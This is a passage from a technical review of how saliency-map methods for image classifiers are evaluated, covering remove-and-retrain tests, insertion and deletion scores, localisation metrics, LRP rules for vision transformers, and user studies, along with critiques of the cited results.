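Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the loss of information from the effect of strange pictures. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Make a map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace a fixed share of each picture's highest-ranked pixels with a constant colour.
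3. Train a new network on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures, and compare it with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

The new network is trained throughout on images containing the fill, so the fill should no longer be an unusual input. If the map highlighted the informative pixels, removing them should reduce accuracy more than removing random pixels does.

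Hooker and colleagues tested SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation, but not LRP, LIME or SHAP. They found that Guided Backpropagation, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking of pixels, and sometimes worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than a single map, and sometimes worse, despite needing far more computation. The version that averages squared gradients did far better than a random ranking, as did VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradients. Hooker and colleagues left this difference largely unexplained.

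ROAR's weakness is that it tests a retrained network rather than the one being explained. Suppose the original network recognises wolves only by the snow, and a correct map marks the snow. Once the snow is removed, the retrained network can learn to use the ears and be almost as accurate, so the correct map looks worthless. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their study because, in their view, it measures which pixels are informative in the data, not which pixels a given model uses. Jain and colleagues likewise call the retrained network a surrogate, whose results may not hold for the original.

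The removed pixels can also reveal the class by their shape. If a map marks the animal exactly, blacking out those pixels leaves an animal-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognise. This may have hurt the results of Guided Backpropagation, whose maps trace outlines. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) separates the information in the pixel values from that in the shape of the mask, and proposes a method called ROAD (remove and debias). *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that ROAD replaces each removed pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours so that the hole is harder to see. ROAD also works without retraining.

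Blurry maps have another advantage in ROAR. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished maps without using the network or the data. This can't add information about the network, yet it often improved the ROAR score. Blurrier masks tended to score better on three datasets, and the same pattern appeared with ROAD. A better ROAR score therefore doesn't show that a map contains more information about the network, and some of squared SmoothGrad's lead may have another cause.

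*Local Additive Feature Attribution* still considers ROAR one of the more defensible tests because it controls explicitly for unnatural pictures. However, ROAR requires a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods at five levels of removal, with three runs each. This was feasible for the small pictures in CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet.

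Guided Backpropagation's poor result on ROAR is compatible with its good result when Binder and colleagues blurred the top-ranked squares. Their test measured how much the original network relied on those squares, whereas ROAR measures how well a new network can classify images when it is trained without the highlighted pixels.

### Four tests, four rankings

Vandersmissen and Oramas compared eight methods on ImageNet photographs, including SmoothGrad and LRP but not Guided Backpropagation, LIME or SHAP. Besides deletion, insertion and ROAD, they used the pointing game, which checks whether the brightest point of a map falls inside a box around the object. These are some of the results for ResNet-50, with each method's place among the eight in brackets:

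| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ROAD (lower is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 (8th) | 0.101 (4th) | 0.447 (8th) | 89% (3rd) |
| LRP | 0.603 (5th) | 0.071 (2nd) | 0.199 (3rd) | 80% (8th) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.500 (7th) | 0.059 (1st) | 0.292 (7th) | 82% (7th) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 (3rd) | 0.169 (7th) | 0.201 (4th) | 86% (4th) |
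| RISE | 0.642 (1st) | 0.134 (6th) | 0.170 (2nd) | 92% (2nd) |

LRP beats SmoothGrad on three of the four tests and loses on the fourth. Integrated Gradients would be the best choice according to the deletion test, but one of the worst according to every other test.

Much of this comes from how fine the map is. With a coarse map, insertion restores whole regions, in which the network can soon recognise an ear or a wheel, while with a fine map it restores scattered pixels that mean little by themselves. But deleting scattered pixels with large gradients can ruin a prediction quickly, as pictures designed to fool a network show. When Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the finished SmoothGrad maps, insertion improved from 0.387 to 0.565 and ROAD from 0.447 to 0.185, which would move SmoothGrad from last place to third on ROAD. Deletion became slightly worse, at 0.109. The blur used no knowledge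 of the network, so it is hard to credit these gains to a better explanation.

They conclude that insertion and deletion reflect opposite ideas of a good map, partly because the two scores had correlations of about −0.7 after being adjusted so that higher meant better for both. These correlations are weak evidence because they too were calculated across photographs within one method. If a network is half as confident about a photograph at every step, both areas are halved, which improves the deletion score and worsens the insertion score for the same map. The changes in the methods' ranks in the table are better evidence.

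Gevaert and colleagues tested 14 methods on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified pictures from each. The methods included SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, LIME and several versions of SHAP, but not LRP. On small grey pictures of digits and clothing, most methods beat a random map on nearly every score. On larger pictures, Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM, which produce coarse maps, did well on the scores where Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP, which produce finer maps, did poorly, and vice versa. Most pairs of scores had low correlations.

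Deep SHAP did better than DeepLIFT on 60 to 80 per cent of ImageNet photographs by most scores, but worse on the majority of handwritten digits by almost all scores. Even within one dataset, most scores gave inconsistent rankings of the methods from picture to picture. The method with the best average score on a dataset can therefore do worse than another on the particular picture a user wants to understand.

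### When a random map wins

Klotz and colleagues applied ten scores to five methods, of which LIME and LRP are relevant here, and added a map of random numbers as a control. They used three collections of satellite images. These are seven of the scores for one collection, DeepGlobe, with higher values counting as better:

| What the score measures | LIME | LRP | Random map | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
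| Correlation between credit and loss of output | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.44 | Occlusion (0.75) |
| Loss of output as whole segments disappear | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.57 | Occlusion (0.68) |
| Average stability under slight noise | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.84 | Random map |
| Worst-case stability under slight noise | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.78 | DeepLIFT (1.00) |
| Top pixels inside the area of the class | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.59 | Grad-CAM (0.74) |
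| Concentration on few pixels | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.19 | DeepLIFT (0.71) |
| Difference between the maps for two classes | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.97 | Random map |

The random map scored highest on the last measure, Random Logit, on all three collections, with 0.96 to 0.98. It draws new noise for each class, so its maps for two classes never look alike. Binder and colleagues had described this weakness in scrambling tests. A high Random Logit score therefore means little by itself, but a low one is informative. LRP scored between 0.22 and 0.29, which fits the evidence that some of its versions hardly respond to the class, although the score would also be lower if two classes depended on the same pixels.

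The method with the best removal scores differed between image collections. When whole segments were removed, Occlusion scored best on DeepGlobe, DeepLIFT on another collection and Grad-CAM on the third.

Klotz and colleagues also rated how reliable the scores themselves are. A reliable score should hardly change when slight noise is added to the picture or the network, but should change clearly when the noise is strong enough to alter the prediction. The two stability scores were among the best rated, although the random map got the best result on one of them in two image collections. A score can therefore behave consistently enough to rate well without picking out faithful maps. The rating is more useful for choosing between versions of one test. For segment removal, the most reliable version deleted the least important segments first and replaced them with an average colour. It was rated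 0.75, compared with 0.61 for deleting the most important first and replacing them with black.

### Where to cut the map

Some scores compare a map with an outline of the object, which requires turning the map into a mask. To do this, the experimenter scales the map to run from 0 to 1 and keeps the pixels above a cut-off. The overlap score, intersection over union (IoU), divides the area shared by the mask and the outlined object by the total area they cover together.

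Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used 500 photographs of skin lesions and a ResNet-18 trained to recognise melanoma. The seven methods included LIME and a version of SmoothGrad that averages Integrated Gradients, but not Guided Backpropagation, LRP or SHAP. XRAI, one of the others, scores whole regions. The overlap with the lesion depended heavily on the cut-off:

| Method | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 |
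|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

LIME ranked fourth of the seven at a cut-off of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, although its score did not change. Its maps probably contained only two values, one for the selected superpixels and one for the rest, so every cut-off produced the same mask.

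Aksoy proposes measuring overlap at cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95 and taking the area under the resulting curve. XRAI scores highest on this measure (0.184), followed by LIME (0.141) and SmoothGrad (0.117). This avoids the arbitrary choice of a single cut-off, but the result still depends on how a method scales its map. For example, squaring every pixel's value leaves the pixels in the same order, but a pixel at 0.6 drops to 0.36 and no longer passes a cut-off of 0.5. One extremely bright pixel can also push all the others below every cut-off. Keeping a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels, such as the top 10 per cent, would avoid both problems.

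*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that, even with an ideal cut-off, an overlap score penalises a faithful map whenever the classifier uses the object's surroundings.

### Established methods as the baseline for a new one

Many of the published scores for LRP, Guided Backpropagation and the other established methods come from papers that introduce a competing method. Its inventors choose the tests, the settings and the versions of the older methods, and they have more reason to tune their own method than the older ones.

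Hirano, Wada and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Lattice Adapter*, provide an example. They added a module that produces heat maps to CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer, and compared it with five older methods. LRP and Guided Backpropagation were among them, but SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP were not. These are the results on photographs of 200 bird species:

| Method | Overlap with the bird | Insertion | Deletion |
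|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.010 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.062 | 0.287 | 0.043 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.161 | 0.430 | 0.209 |
| Attention Lattice Adapter | 0.693 | 0.704 | 0.007 |

LRP's overlap is zero to three decimal places, yet its deletion score is nearly as good as the best method's. A map can lie entirely on the bird and still have an overlap near zero. Suppose the bird covers 20,000 pixels and a fine-grained map has 400 pixels above the cut-off, all of them on the bird. The overlap is 400/20,000, or 0.02. A blob of 30,000 pixels that covers the whole bird and 10,000 pixels of background scores 20,000/30,000, or 0.67. The overlap score therefore favors maps that fill in the bird's outline, even if the network uses only the beak.

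Hirano and colleagues made overlap their main measure, which also affected the design of their own method. Without one of its training steps, the method did slightly better on insertion minus deletion (0.702 against 0.697) but much worse on overlap (0.495 against 0.693). The method retrains part of the network, so its maps describe an altered classifier.

Such tables do not reliably rank even the older methods. Guided Backpropagation had a better insertion score than LRP on the bird photographs, but LRP led by 0.314 to 0.107 on ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines.

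Other new methods are designed for the test itself. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that optimises the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, and judges it by the difference between those areas, though with two different fills. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a method to rank pixels and reports deletion and insertion scores averaged over black, average-colour and blurred fills. Using several fills makes it harder to score well through a lucky choice of fill, but a method trained for a test should do well on it whether or not its maps are more faithful in other respects.

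Rawal and colleagues show that this advantage can result from how a score alters the input. Many scores are computed by making altered copies of an input, using the map as a linear model to predict the classifier's outputs on them, and measuring the error. The best possible map for such a score is the linear model that most closely fits the classifier's outputs on those copies. With squared error and copies made by adding random noise, that map is a form of LIME, and it approaches the gradient as the noise shrinks towards zero. If the copies instead switch features between their actual and average values, with SHAP's weights, SHAP scores best. The argument doesn't depend on what the inputs represent, so it applies to images too.

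A method's ranking also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which proposes a method for very large images, reports the share of positive credit inside a box around the evidence. On crops of tissue scans, the new method came first among the methods that ran at every image size. When the comparison included Partition SHAP and SHAPBPT, which did not run at the largest sizes, the new method came second or third, with no significant difference from the leader. The paper also notes that the share of credit inside the box depends on how a method scales its map and where it sets zero, and it repeats some comparisons using only the pixels' ranks.

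## From convolutional networks to vision transformers

Most of the comparisons so far used CNNs such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, and a method that does well on a CNN may do badly on them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana et al., 2026) tested this by applying 13 methods to eight classifiers, using the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S. The methods include SmoothGrad, LIME, Gradient SHAP and, on one classifier, AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers.

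The benchmark leaves out Guided Backpropagation, which changes what happens at a ReLU. Transformers usually have GELU instead, a smoother function that lets small negative values through, so a program that changes only the ReLUs would return the plain gradient. Hirano and colleagues' comparison on CLIP's transformer did include Guided Backpropagation.

### Why attention needs new LRP rules

ViT-B/16, the plainest transformer in the benchmark, cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. An extra class token gathers the information for the final decision. In each attention step, the network computes a query, a key and a value from every token. It compares each query with all the keys, turns the results into weights with softmax, and adds up the values using those weights:

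A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), O = A·V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, A contains the attention weights, and O is the output.

The usual LRP rules assume that a layer's weights are fixed after training, but the attention weights in A depend on the image just as the values in V do, so both should receive relevance. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat et al., 2024) shows that applying the epsilon rule to both counts the relevance twice. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, and the result has a relevance of 2. The rule gives all 2 to the value when it treats the attention weight as fixed, and all 2 to the attention weight when it treats the value as fixed, so the total doubles to 4. AttnLRP instead gives each factor 1. Shapley values with a baseline of zero give the same result, because neither factor contributes anything without the other.

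Softmax causes a different problem, because part of its output doesn't come from any input. If all N inputs are zero, each output is still 1/N. Some earlier versions of LRP passed all the relevance to the inputs anyway. An input of zero could then receive relevance, and the next step of the backward pass had to divide by a number close to zero. AttnLRP instead approximates softmax by a linear function at the actual inputs and leaves the remainder in a constant term. In a language model, Achtibat and colleagues saw relevance values of up to 10¹⁵ with those earlier versions, compared with at most 4 for AttnLRP.

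Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each token to a standard mean and spread. The tokens (3, 1) and (6, 2) both become (1, −1). Since doubling the token doesn't change the output, gradient times input adds up to zero across this step, and basic LRP loses nearly all its relevance there. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified layer normalisation and the attention heads as the main causes of unreliable explanations. AttnLRP uses that paper's fix for normalisation, which treats the divisor as a constant so that relevance passes through.

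*Revisiting LRP* argues that existing LRP rules for transformers lose the relevance that belongs to position because they ignore positional encoding, the numbers that represent where each patch was in the image.

### AttnLRP and SmoothGrad in a pixel-removal test

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on ViT-B/16 with 3,200 ImageNet photographs. They removed pixels in two orders, least important first and most important first, and measured the area between the two resulting class-score curves. A larger area is better.

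| Map | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 |
| Kernel SHAP | 4.71 |
| LRP with attention weights held constant, epsilon rule | 2.53 |
| LRP with attention weights held constant, gamma rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP, gamma rule | 6.19 |

Most of AttnLRP's lead comes from the gamma rule, which was already in use for CNNs. Switching from epsilon to gamma adds 3.53 to the older version, and the new attention rules add only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues found that γ must be tuned to the model and the data, so a user who applies AttnLRP with an arbitrary γ may not get this result.

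SmoothGrad did no better than a random map, even after the experimenters tuned its noise level. This may be partly because the test replaced hidden pixels with zero, which Picard and colleagues had found to favour methods that multiply by the pixel value. Kernel SHAP, which used 100 superpixels and 2,000 altered copies, is closer to what the test measures because it also hides parts of the picture. The study did not include LIME.

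### Where the brightest point falls

Nishankar and colleagues instead used the pointing game. The table gives the share of photographs in which the brightest point fell inside the object's box:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| AttnLRP | not applicable | 0.83 |
| Random point | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

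SmoothGrad and AttnLRP are nearly equal here, although they were far apart in the pixel-removal test. The two results are compatible because the pixel-removal test uses the order of all the pixels, while this test uses a single pixel. Nishankar and colleagues also took absolute values, so a pixel that counts strongly against the class is as bright as one that counts strongly for it.

All three methods tested on both classifiers did worse on the transformer, and Gradient SHAP declined the most. Its score of 0.70 is less than a quarter of the way from a random point's score to a perfect one, compared with about four fifths of the way on ResNet-50.

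Some of the loss between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 may be due to newer networks or their training rather than to attention. The follow-up study *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani et al., 2026) added ConvNeXt-B, a newer CNN without attention. SmoothGrad scored 0.89 on it, LIME 0.84 and Gradient SHAP 0.79. LIME did slightly worse on this CNN than on ViT-B/16. The study also added DeiT-B, which has almost the same design as ViT-B/16 but was trained differently. SmoothGrad scored 0.90 on DeiT-B, compared with 0.85 on ViT-B/16.

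The precision of these scores is uncertain. The follow-up repeats most of the benchmark's scores exactly but reports a sample of 100 photographs instead of 1,000. For five of the eight classifiers, 53 of the 55 scores are even hundredths, such as 0.86 or 0.92, a pattern that would be expected with 50 photographs but would almost never occur with 1,000. Even with 100 photographs, a score of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.04. LIME's lead of 0.02 over SmoothGrad on ViT-B/16 could therefore easily be due to chance, while SmoothGrad's fall from 0.97 to 0.85 is probably real.

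The figures for Gradient SHAP are the least trustworthy. In the follow-up they are lower on all seven of the benchmark's transformers, and on one the score falls from 0.86 to 0.64. The original benchmark gives its stability scores on those seven classifiers to three decimals, but they all end in zero, so someone seems to have rounded them. AttnLRP's score on ViT-B/16 also fell, from 0.83 to 0.78.

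### From the box to the exact outline

Scoring a map against a box is lenient, because a bright point can miss the object and still count as a hit if it falls inside the box. The average box in the benchmark covers 59 per cent of the picture, while the average object covers 18 per cent. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured how much of each map's total credit fell inside the object's exact outline. A random map would score 0.18 on this measure.

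| Method | ResNet-50, peak in box | ResNet-50, credit in outline | ViT-B/16, peak in box | ViT-B/16, credit in outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.56 |

On ResNet-50, SmoothGrad's brightest point was almost always inside the object's box, but 54 per cent of the map's credit fell outside the object. SmoothGrad's averaging improved the peak score much more than the share of credit on the object, which rose by only 2 percentage points over the plain gradient. On ViT-B/16, that share rose by 10 points. No method placed more than 60 per cent of its credit on the object for any classifier. On Swin-B, another transformer, Grad-CAM's peak was in the box every time, but only 51 per cent of its credit was on the object.

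Nishankar and colleagues did not compute the outline score for LIME, Gradient SHAP or AttnLRP, so these methods' maps may be equally scattered despite their high scores for the peak.

Like other scores that compare a map with the object's outline, neither of these establishes what the classifier used. Photographers also tend to place the object in the middle. In the HiLRP study, a fixed bright blob at the centre of the image beat every explanation method on two other localisation scores. A map that beats a random point may therefore be no better than guessing that the object is in the centre.

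### Do rankings carry over?

Besides ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, the benchmark covers six later models. Swin-B restricts attention to small windows, PVT-v2 shrinks the grid of keys and values, MaxViT-S combines local and long-range attention, and MobileViT-v2 mixes attention with convolutions. Two sizes of EfficientViT replace the softmax with a linear formula that takes less computation.

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each classifier by how often the peak fell in the box, then compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between two classifiers was 0.35 (95 per cent interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The correlation between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT was only 0.17. Knowing which method localises best on one classifier therefore helps only a little in predicting which will localise best on another.

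Two things lower this correlation but reveal little about the methods compared here. On MobileViT-v2, nine of the eleven scores are between 0.88 and 0.92, so their order is mostly chance. The ranks of Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ also change a lot between classifiers. Grad-CAM ties for first place on ResNet-50 and comes last on the larger EfficientViT, where its score of 0.55 is below that of a random point. The order of SmoothGrad, LIME and Gradient SHAP is steadier. Gradient SHAP has the lowest score of the three on seven of the eight classifiers, and SmoothGrad scores higher than LIME on five and lower on three.

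Pixel-removal tests show a similar reversal for Grad-CAM. In *Learn to Rank*, Grad-CAM's insertion score on a ConvNeXt was 0.627, better than the 0.591 of the paper's own trained method. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM scored 0.498, worse than the trained method's 0.611.

The classifiers also range in size from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of a design from that of its size. With only eight classifiers, its significance test can distinguish two methods only if their average ranks, out of eleven, differ by at least 5.34 places. SmoothGrad has the best average rank for localisation, 2.9, and is significantly better than the plain gradient and gradient times input. LIME (4.5) and Gradient SHAP (7.3) are not significantly worse than SmoothGrad.

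### Stability under slight noise

The clearest difference between SmoothGrad and LIME is in stability. Nishankar and colleagues added slight noise to each photograph three times and measured the largest change in the map. Lower scores are better:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Range over all eight classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.24 to 0.70 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.96 | 1.42 | 0.95 to 1.61 |
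| LIME | 1.31 | 1.68 | 1.27 to 3.18 |
| AttnLRP | not applicable | 0.93 | not applicable |

SmoothGrad's average rank for stability is 2.6, compared with 8.3 for Gradient SHAP and 9.9 for LIME. Both gaps exceed the benchmark's significance threshold of 5.34, though the benchmark used only one random seed. We would expect SmoothGrad to be more stable because it already averages over noisy copies of the image, so a little more noise hardly affects its explanation. With LIME, noise can shift the borders of the superpixels as well as the classifier's outputs.

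Attention rollout, however, was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, with a score of 0.09. It multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and produces the same map for every class. The map's brightest point fell in the box in 64 per cent of the photographs, barely more often than a random point.

LIME was also the slowest of the four methods in the table, at about 1.5 seconds per picture, compared with 57 milliseconds for AttnLRP, 33 for Gradient SHAP and 21 for SmoothGrad. The SmoothGrad figure is hard to believe, because Nishankar and colleagues report 32 milliseconds for a single plain gradient and SmoothGrad has to compute several, but LIME was still clearly slower than the others.

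### A faithfulness score that measured almost nothing

Faithfulness Correlation, the benchmark's main test of faithfulness, found no clear difference between the methods. It changes a random set of 224 pixels, records how much the classifier's output falls, and repeats this 20 times. The score is the correlation between the fall in output and the total credit the map assigned to the changed pixels. Every method's average on every classifier was between −0.07 and 0.09. A statistical test found no evidence that any method differed from the others (p = 0.57).

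The HiLRP study attributes this to the classifiers, arguing that modern transformers hardly react when part of a picture is masked. A simpler explanation is that the test changed too few pixels. A set of 224 pixels is less than half a per cent of the picture, and changing them may have almost no effect on any classifier when they are scattered at random. ResNet-50's scores were also close to zero. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√19, or 0.23, which was also the typical standard deviation of the scores for individual photographs. The scores therefore probably reflect little except chance, and larger regions with more repetitions might have separated the methods. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings and leave others to future work.

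A second score, Faithfulness Estimate, compares the credit given to pixels with the drop in the classifier's output as they are removed in groups of 448. It varied more, but inconsistently: SmoothGrad scored 0.11 on ResNet-50, −0.03 on ViT-B/16 and −0.33 on MaxViT-S. The differences between methods were just short of significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.055). With only eight classifiers, this result is too weak to establish whether the methods differ on this score.

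### When LRP runs but its numbers no longer add up

Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP only to ViT-B/16 because AttnLRP has no published rules for the attention in the six later designs. Software may still produce a map for these designs by using ordinary gradients wherever a rule is missing. The HiLRP study tested this on five of the designs. The relevance should add up to roughly the class score, but it added up to zero on four classifiers and to about three times the score on Swin-B.

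The maps nevertheless did well on the usual localisation test. The peak fell in the box 98 per cent of the time on Swin-B and between 80 and 93 per cent of the time on the other four models. This test measures only where the relevance is, so it can't show that the values no longer represent shares of the score. Adding up the relevance would have exposed the fault and takes almost no time.

HiLRP, the study's proposed method, breaks attention and the steps that shrink the grid into four kinds of operation and gives each kind its own rule. On the same five classifiers, its relevance added up to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the class score. That is better than zero or three times the score, but on some of the classifiers most of the score is still lost before it reaches the pixels. This loss matters less to a user who only wants to know where to look than to one who wants to read the map as a breakdown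 of the score.

Nishankar and colleagues also compared several maps in the HiLRP study with Shapley values for patches of the picture, estimated from 64 random orders on 50 photographs. This tests directly whether cheaper methods can stand in for SHAP on a transformer:

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
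| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Plain gradient | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The numbers are rank correlations, with a margin of error of about 0.06. SmoothGrad correlates with the Shapley values more strongly than the plain gradient does, but its correlation of about 0.3 is too low for it to replace them. HiLRP's correlation is higher, though on Swin-T its lead over Grad-CAM is within the margin of error.

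## What people can learn from the heat maps

To find out whether a heat map teaches people anything about a classifier, experimenters have to show them the map and ask them questions about the classifier, which pixel-removal tests and localisation scores don't do. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with Guided Backpropagation, LIME and Grad-CAM, but not SmoothGrad, SHAP or LRP.

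### Estimating accuracy from three maps

The participants were graduates in information and communication technology, recruited online. The final sample had 168 people, and the main analyses cover 166. About half had no experience with heat maps. Each person saw maps from only one of the three methods.

The classifier was ResNet-50, and the photographs came from 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, participants looked at three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of the class the network labels correctly. They then predicted whether the network would correctly label each of six more photographs of the class.

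| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the accuracy estimate, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Difference from Grad-CAM (95% interval) | – | 2.2 (0.2 to 4.2) | 3.2 (1.3 to 5.1) |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Difference from Grad-CAM, in points (95% interval) | – | 2 (−1 to 5) | 3 (1 to 6) |

Grad-CAM did best, but only by a few points, and its lead over Guided Backpropagation on single photographs could be due to chance. The experiment found no significant difference between Guided Backpropagation and LIME on either task. The display may also have helped Grad-CAM. Its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, while the photograph was faint behind the LIME maps and absent behind the Guided Backpropagation maps, though all groups saw the original picture above each map.

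Every group saw maps, so the experiment can't show that any of the methods helped. ResNet-50 labels about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the photographs in the second task were a random sample, a person who always answered "correct" would have been wrong about 25 per cent of the time, which is much lower than 37 per cent.

The results are also limited as evidence about faithfulness because participants were instructed that a map highlighting the animal's distinctive features suggests a good classifier, and one highlighting unrelated areas a poor one. Anyone who twice failed a comprehension test on this rule had to leave. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow and is right 90 per cent of the time because most huskies in the collection stand in snow. A participant who followed the rule would estimate a low accuracy from a faithful map, which would highlight the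 snow, but would make a better estimate from an unfaithful map that always outlined the dog.

### Seven scores for the same maps

Kares and colleagues also computed seven mathematical scores for the maps:

| Score | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Correlation between credit and output as pixels return (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
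| Share of credit inside the object's box (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Change under slight noise (lower is better) | 0.91 | 1.67 | 0.90 |
| Entropy, a measure of complexity (lower is better) | 10.5 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| Sparseness | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

Guided Backpropagation was best on four scores, and possibly five, although people did better with Grad-CAM. The possible fifth is sparseness, which Kares and colleagues treat as better when it is low. That would make Guided Backpropagation's maps the simplest of the three by entropy but the most complex by sparseness. Higher sparseness probably means a simpler map, because the order of the methods on sparseness is exactly the reverse of their order on entropy. Also, Quantus, the software library they used, calculates sparseness as a Gini index, which is higher when the credit is concentrated on fewer pixels.

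They then tested whether people made better estimates for classes whose maps had better scores. With seven scores and three methods, there were 21 tests. Twelve were significant, and seven of these went in the unexpected direction. With Grad-CAM and LIME, for example, people made better estimates when the maps were less stable under noise. Reversing the sparseness scale would turn two of the seven into expected results. Deletion and the share of credit inside the box were each significant for two methods, always in the expected direction. The result for the box makes sense because the instructions had told people to check whether the map was on the object.

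These associations are weaker evidence than their statistical significance suggests, because they rest on only 12 classes. The statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not between classes, so it treated about 55 estimates of the same class as separate evidence about that class's maps. If one class happened to have unstable maps and an accuracy that was easy to guess, the model would count that coincidence about 55 times.

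### Maps against no maps

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues tested LRP maps on 64 people with a technical background. Participants had to predict whether a VGG-16 network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. Before each prediction, they saw 12 similar pictures with the network's answers. Half the participants also saw LRP maps of these examples, made with the alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1), and the other half did not. Those who saw maps predicted correctly 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for those who didn't (p = 0.045).

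The gain is small, and the result looks worse given the mix of pictures. The network detected the animal in ten of the 14 pictures, and was wrong in four of those ten. A participant who always answered "yes" would therefore have been right 71 per cent of the time, although participants had no way of knowing this.

The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. Of the features that participants with maps thought the network used, 84 per cent were parts of the animal or other things a map can highlight, compared with 55 per cent for participants without maps. People who saw maps mentioned legs and tails more often, and colour and background less. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast, which can affect the output but have no location in the picture.

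In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) had people learn a classifier's habits from examples and then predict its answers. Each participant saw 15 training pictures in three sessions, with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. After each session came seven new pictures without maps. There were three tasks, with about 30 people per group in each: a husky and wolf classifier that relied on the background, a classifier of two plant families by their leaves, and a ResNet-50 that often confused red foxes with kit foxes. One control group saw maps of whatever stands out in a picture, made without the classifier. These are some of the average results over the three sessions:

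| Correct predictions | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map made without the classifier | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

SmoothGrad was the only one of the six methods tested that helped significantly on both huskies and leaves, and none of the six helped with foxes. The study did not include LIME, SHAP, Guided Backpropagation or LRP. The control group rules out the possibility that any heat map would help, for example by making people look more carefully.

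Colin and colleagues also compared these results with deletion scores and found no positive relation. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful to people.

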